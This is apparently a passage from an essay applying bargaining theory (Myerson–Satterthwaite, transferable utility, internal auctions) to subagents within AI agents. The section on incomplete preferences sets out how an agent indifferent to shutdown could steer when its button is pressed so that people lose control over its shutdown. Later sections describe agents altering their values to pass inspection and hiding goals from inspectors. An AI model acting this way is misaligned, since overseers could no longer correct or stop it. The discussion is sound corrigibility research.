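The theorem does not rule out the contract above. Both subagents gain from replacing mushroom with anchovy on one night and anchovy with pepperoni on another, however strongly they feel about the toppings, so neither has to learn anything about the other. The same is true of trade at a fixed price that every possible buyer and seller would accept.

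The theorem becomes relevant with a different menu. Suppose every night starts with a cheese pizza, and the subagents are offered anchovy and pepperoni equally often. The first subagent prefers pepperoni to cheese and cheese to anchovy, and the second has the opposite ranking. The second could accept pepperoni on some nights in exchange for the first accepting anchovy on others.

The two subagents are bargaining as one buyer and one seller. The first buys pepperoni nights from the second, and the price is the number of anchovy nights it accepts for each one. The most the buyer will pay depends on how much it dislikes anchovy, the least the seller will take depends on how much it dislikes pepperoni, and each knows only its own limit.

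Suppose both limits are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best voluntary arrangement then loses 15.6% of the possible gains, measured in anchovy nights. If the first subagent would pay up to 0.6 anchovy nights for a pepperoni night and the second would accept 0.45, both would gain from trading at a price of 0.5. But the best arrangement allows a trade only when the first subagent's limit exceeds the second's by at least 0.25, so they don't trade and keep eating cheese.

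### Whether incomplete preferences can last

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants some preferences to stay incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have no preference about when people shut them down, and to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to make paperclips can either allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of shutting down early with one paperclip and a 10% chance of shutting down late with three. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of shutting down early with none and a 90% chance of shutting down late with two. Resisting raises the expected number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8. But whether shutdown comes early or late, resisting leaves the agent with one paperclip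 fewer. An agent that only compares outcomes with the same shutdown time therefore allows shutdown.

Wentworth explains in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* how the logic of the pizza contract could undermine such proposals. Suppose an agent has preferences among the outcomes in which nobody presses its shutdown button, but no preference between any of those and an outcome in which somebody does. It could cause the button to be pressed in some cases that would otherwise have turned out badly, and prevent the button from being pressed in others to reach a better outcome. With the right probabilities, the agent gains while the overall chance of shutdown stays the same, but people no longer control when it shuts down.

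Private information would be an unreliable safeguard against this. Like the mushroom contract, the exchange can benefit both sides however strong their preferences are, so subagents could agree to it without learning each other's values. This follows from the bargaining theory, and Thornley's proposal does not require bargaining to fail.

Thornley objects that agents need not complete their preferences to avoid losses. An agent with incomplete preferences might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, leaving it worse off than when it started. It can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that a suitable rule for choosing plans keeps such agents from pursuing one plan when they prefer another they could have followed.

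Planning does not remove the incentive for the pizza contract, though, because the contract is a plan that benefits both subagents from the start. Thornley replies to Wentworth that completing preferences can fill gaps but cannot reverse preferences the agent already has. In the paperclip example, resisting is already worse for each shutdown time, so filling gaps should not make the agent resist. This argument depends on resistance having a downside.

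Thornley concedes in *The shutdown problem* that agents following such plans act to some extent as if they were completing their preferences, and could eventually act as if they had completed them entirely if they faced a wide enough variety of choices. Petersen's results are more optimistic. Petersen proves that agents that do not know what choices lie ahead always leave some options unranked, and complete none of their preferences unless new options appear.

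Part of the disagreement is about what it means to lack a preference. Thornley means that the agent chooses at random between two options, whereas Wentworth means that it won't give up either one to get the other. A committee with vetoes fits Wentworth's definition.

### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, treats bargaining among subagents as a general model of intelligent agency. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests thinking of an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves and bargain over how the agent develops. An early goal could keep some influence over a much more capable later self if the subagents honour old agreements. Ngo admits it is unclear what would make such agreements binding. One possibility is that an agent keeps its past self's commitments because, if it broke them, it would have little reason to expect its future self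 to keep the commitments it makes now.

In 2025 Ngo made incentive compatibility central to the theory. Someone who knows the subagents' utilities can easily write down a weighted sum of them, but the subagents usually have to ask one another, and each may lie. Ngo therefore expects them to agree on a procedure that each does best by following, such as letting one divide a cake and the other choose. They might also vote, take responsibility for different decisions, or pick a subagent at random to decide. A procedure can also deal with problems that nobody foresaw when the subagents agreed to it.

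Ngo illustrates the trouble with weighted sums using Alice and Bob, who each value every extra slice of cake as much as the last. Unless the weights are equal, the merged agent gives all the cake to one of them. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so the smallest incentive can determine who does. One reader objected that Alice and Bob should happily agree to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since before learning who that is, each would expect to get more cake this way. Ngo answered that this would reward lying about costs, and that the loser would want to abandon the deal.

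Another reader argued that merging agents should want an outcome that neither could improve without hurting the other, which usually means maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that this might require giving one agent power that the other could not trust it with. Each might prefer to keep some power and accept some inefficiency. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voluntary participation can lead to inefficiency even if both agents keep every promise.

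### The market model inside an agent

To apply the market results to subagents, we need a counterpart for each part of the model. The following table is an extrapolation from the market literature.

| Part of the model | In a market | Inside an agent | Where the match may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they trade | Identical units of a good | Computing time, attention or control over separate decisions | Subagents cannot divide a joint policy |
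| Money | Dollars that all traders value equally | Credits, or influence over later decisions | Influence may be worth more to some subagents than to others |
| Who can refuse | Every trader | Every subagent with a veto | Training or a central controller may impose the outcome |
| Who sets the price | An auctioneer, using bids and offers | A fixed rule that the subagents accept | One subagent may control the rule |
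| What is private | Each trader's reservation value | How much each subagent would gain from a resource | Subagents may be able to inspect one another, or may not know their own values |

Money is probably the part of the market model that fits subagents least well. The market results assume that payments only move value from one trader to another, without changing the total. Suppose instead that a subagent trades a vote tomorrow for computing time today. If it expects tomorrow's decision to matter greatly, it may lose more by giving up the vote than the recipient gains.

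The right to refuse also requires a clear account of what each party has after refusing. A trader who refuses keeps its goods and money. A subagent usually can't leave the agent, so what it gets by refusing depends on what the agent does when its parts disagree.

### Why efficient trade creates a single utility function

If subagents have something that works like money, they have what economists call transferable utility. Each subagent's payoff is then v(x) + t, where x is what the whole agent does, v(x) is the value of x to that subagent, and t is the payment it receives. The payments add up to zero, so efficient trade makes the whole agent maximise the sum of the subagents' values.

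Suppose option X is worth 6 to the first subagent and 2 to the second, while option Y is worth 3 and 9. If the agent switches from X to Y, the first loses 3 and the second gains 7. If the second also pays the first 5, each gains 2, so choosing X was inefficient. The same argument works for any option that does not have the largest total value. An efficient group therefore always chooses the option with the largest total, and that total is a complete utility function for the whole agent.

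The combined agent can have different preferences from its parts. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker warns against thinking of a market as an agent. The other replies that the market's participants may have preferences over goods, while the market has preferences over who gets which goods.

Private information weakens this link between efficiency and coherence. Suppose two subagents have values for an item that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under the best voluntary arrangement, the item moves only if the subagent without it values it at least 0.25 more than the one that has it. Their values differ by less than this wedge about 44% of the time, and the item then stays where it started. An observer would see an agent that won't swap either allocation for the other, which is the same pattern that incomplete preferences produce. With five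 subagents on each side, the wedge falls to about 0.09, so the pattern appears only when values are much closer together. This connection comes from combining the two literatures, not from either alone.

Without transferable utility, even an efficient choice need not maximise the sum of the subagents' utilities. If the second subagent cannot compensate the first, the first will veto a switch from X to Y. In another decision, the current option might be worth 2 to the first and 6 to the second, and the alternative 9 to the first and 3 to the second. The second would then veto the switch.

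No fixed weights explain both choices. The first subagent's utility would need at least 70% of the total weight to explain why the agent stays at X, but at most 30% to explain the second choice. If the subagents considered the decisions together, they could accept both switches and raise each one's total from 8 to 12. Each would concede on one decision in return for a concession on the other, as in the pizza contract. But they can only do this if they foresee both decisions or trust each other to return favours.

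### Many small subagents or a few large ones

The market results suggest that an agent with many small subagents will often be more coherent than one with a few large ones when the subagents can divide the resources at stake. With uniform values, five subagents on each side would lose only about 1% of the possible gains. The 1/m² rate comes from models of goods markets, so applying it to minds or AI systems is an extrapolation.

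The subagents' values also have to be independent enough for extra subagents to narrow the range of possible prices. A thousand copies of one AI model might want computing time for the same reason and value it equally, and if they acted together, they would have as much bargaining power as a single large subagent. If the subagents are specialised, only two or three may want any particular resource, however many the agent contains. But even two large subagents can waste little if they have many independent values and link their decisions.

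When subagents must all share one policy, bargaining becomes less efficient as their number grows. Suppose several subagents always eat the same pizza and are considering a permanent change of topping. Each privately knows how much it would gain or lose from the change, and these amounts are uniformly distributed between a loss of 0.3 and a gain of 0.7. The average gain is 0.2, so a large group would almost certainly benefit overall.

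If the subagents cannot compensate one another, two will both favour the change 49% of the time, but ten will all favour it less than 3% of the time. If they can, the problem is the same as that of the playground that costs 0.3 per family, where the best voluntary arrangement loses 12% of the possible gains with two members and 78% with ten. A large committee of subagents with vetoes would therefore nearly always fail to agree, like the groups Mailath and Postlewaite studied.

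The mushroom contract described earlier can work in a group of any size if everyone knows that each member gains from it. Problems arise when some members might lose and only they know whether they would.

An agent can avoid this difficulty by taking away its subagents' vetoes. Ngo suggests combining a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for actions and voting for values. In one version of the voting, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which encourages subagents to switch their votes to compromises. The bargaining results support using different procedures for different decisions, though Ngo's argument does not rest on convergence rates. Markets suit resources that subagents can divide, while a large group needs a way to overrule its members on joint policies.

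### Subagents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when every subagent gains from being part of a larger agent. They represent each subagent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, and treat the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the subagent's utility. A subagent therefore prefers outcomes it considers more probable. To get the larger agent's probabilities, they raise each subagent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiply the results together for each outcome, and rescale the products to add up to one.

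With only two outcomes, two subagents with different distributions cannot both gain, because the combined probability always lies between theirs. If one subagent gives the first outcome a probability of 60% and the other gives it 80%, the combination suits the 60% subagent better than its own distribution but suits the 80% subagent worse.

With three outcomes, both subagents can gain. Suppose one gives the outcomes probabilities of 85%, 13% and 2%, and the other gives them 85%, 2% and 13%. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are about 89%, 5% and 5%. The outcome they both favour becomes more likely, and each subagent's expected utility rises from about −0.482 to −0.464.

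A particular group may not be able to do this. Lee and colleagues prove that there are groups of every size in which at least one member loses, whatever positive weights the larger agent uses. They also show that a subagent can gain from joining a larger agent while one of its own parts loses. For instance, a study group might benefit a student's academic ambitions but not the part that wants to sleep. Splitting subagents into smaller ones can therefore create members that object to an arrangement their parent accepted.

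These subagents make no payments, so those who gain cannot compensate those who lose. The model also leaves out private information and lying, so it shows that conflict can prevent unanimous agreement even when all the subagents' preferences are known.

### Auctions for the right to act

Researchers have begun to build AI systems with internal markets. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a system in which programs bid at each step for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the program that acted before it, collects any reward from its action, and then receives the next winner's bid. In equilibrium, each program has an incentive to bid the total future reward it expects and to choose the action that maximizes that total.

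*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same payment rule to agents based on language models. Each agent can do only part of a task, such as planning or checking an answer. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and creates variations of those that grow rich. On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%. The same model working alone scored 51.9%.

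These results show that payments can help organise subagents, but they don't test how subagents bargain with private information. Qi and colleagues give each agent a fixed bid when it joins, slightly above the highest competing bid, so that the system tries the agent at least once. Because the bid is fixed, the agent cannot later shade it to get a better price.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) applies a similar payment rule to agents that it models as self-interested bidders.

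Auctions for the right to act next can avoid the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem if the subagent that has just acted cannot refuse to sell, because then only the bidders' private values affect who acts next. Suppose five strategic bidders draw their values independently from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, and the winner pays its own bid. Each bids four fifths of its value, so the bidder with the highest value still wins.

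Bid shading could still distort rewards for earlier work. If every winner paid only 80% of what its turn was worth, an agent that acted five steps before the final one would receive about a third of the final reward. An agent whose early work was essential might then go bankrupt. This calculation is simplified, but it shows why a system that works with fixed bids might behave differently if its subagents learned to bid strategically.

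### Revealing values on conditions

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that traders can pretend to value an item more or less than they do, so it would not apply if subagents could prove their values. But revealing a value too early can weaken a subagent's bargaining position. If the seller in the opening example proves that its item is worth $48 to it, a buyer who values the item at $52 can offer barely more than $48.

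In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study agents that can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on others' commitments. The seller could reveal its value only to a buyer committed to revealing its own and splitting the gain equally. They would then trade at $50, and both would gain without an outside subsidy. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that, under certain conditions, conditional disclosure makes ex post efficient outcomes possible in equilibrium.

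The same idea could help a large group choose a joint policy. If ten subagents can prove how much a policy would benefit or harm them, those who gain could compensate those who lose, each contributing in proportion to its gain. Everyone could end up better off whenever the total gain exceeded the total loss. This application to subagents is an inference from the general result.

The subagents would need a reliable way to inspect one another. In the discussion of Ngo's 2025 proposal, one reader pointed to a scheme by Tim Freeman in which two agents jointly supervise the construction of a successor, so both can see what program it runs, and one agent then hands its resources over to the successor. Ngo replied that the agents can learn the successor's goals this way only if its program contains a utility function that others can read. If the successor is a neural network, they might learn very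 little about its goals from inspecting its code.

Even if inspection were perfect, a subagent could gain by changing its values. Ngo imagines one that demands more cake, saying it will get very angry otherwise. This may be a lie at first, but the subagent could then change itself so that it really would get angry, and pass the inspection. The reader suggested using records of how each agent was trained to find out its original values. Ngo doubted that this would work between equally intelligent agents, since an agent's ability to hide its goals may grow as fast as another's ability to detect them.

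Some subagents also benefit from secrecy. A seller with a very low value would give up a large information rent by revealing that value, so it may prefer not to. The others can refuse to deal with it unless it discloses, but if it has private reasons to hold out, they may have to carry out that threat and lose the gains from trade. A subagent that discloses has to trust the others to use the information only as they promised, including in later bargains that the original commitment did not cover.
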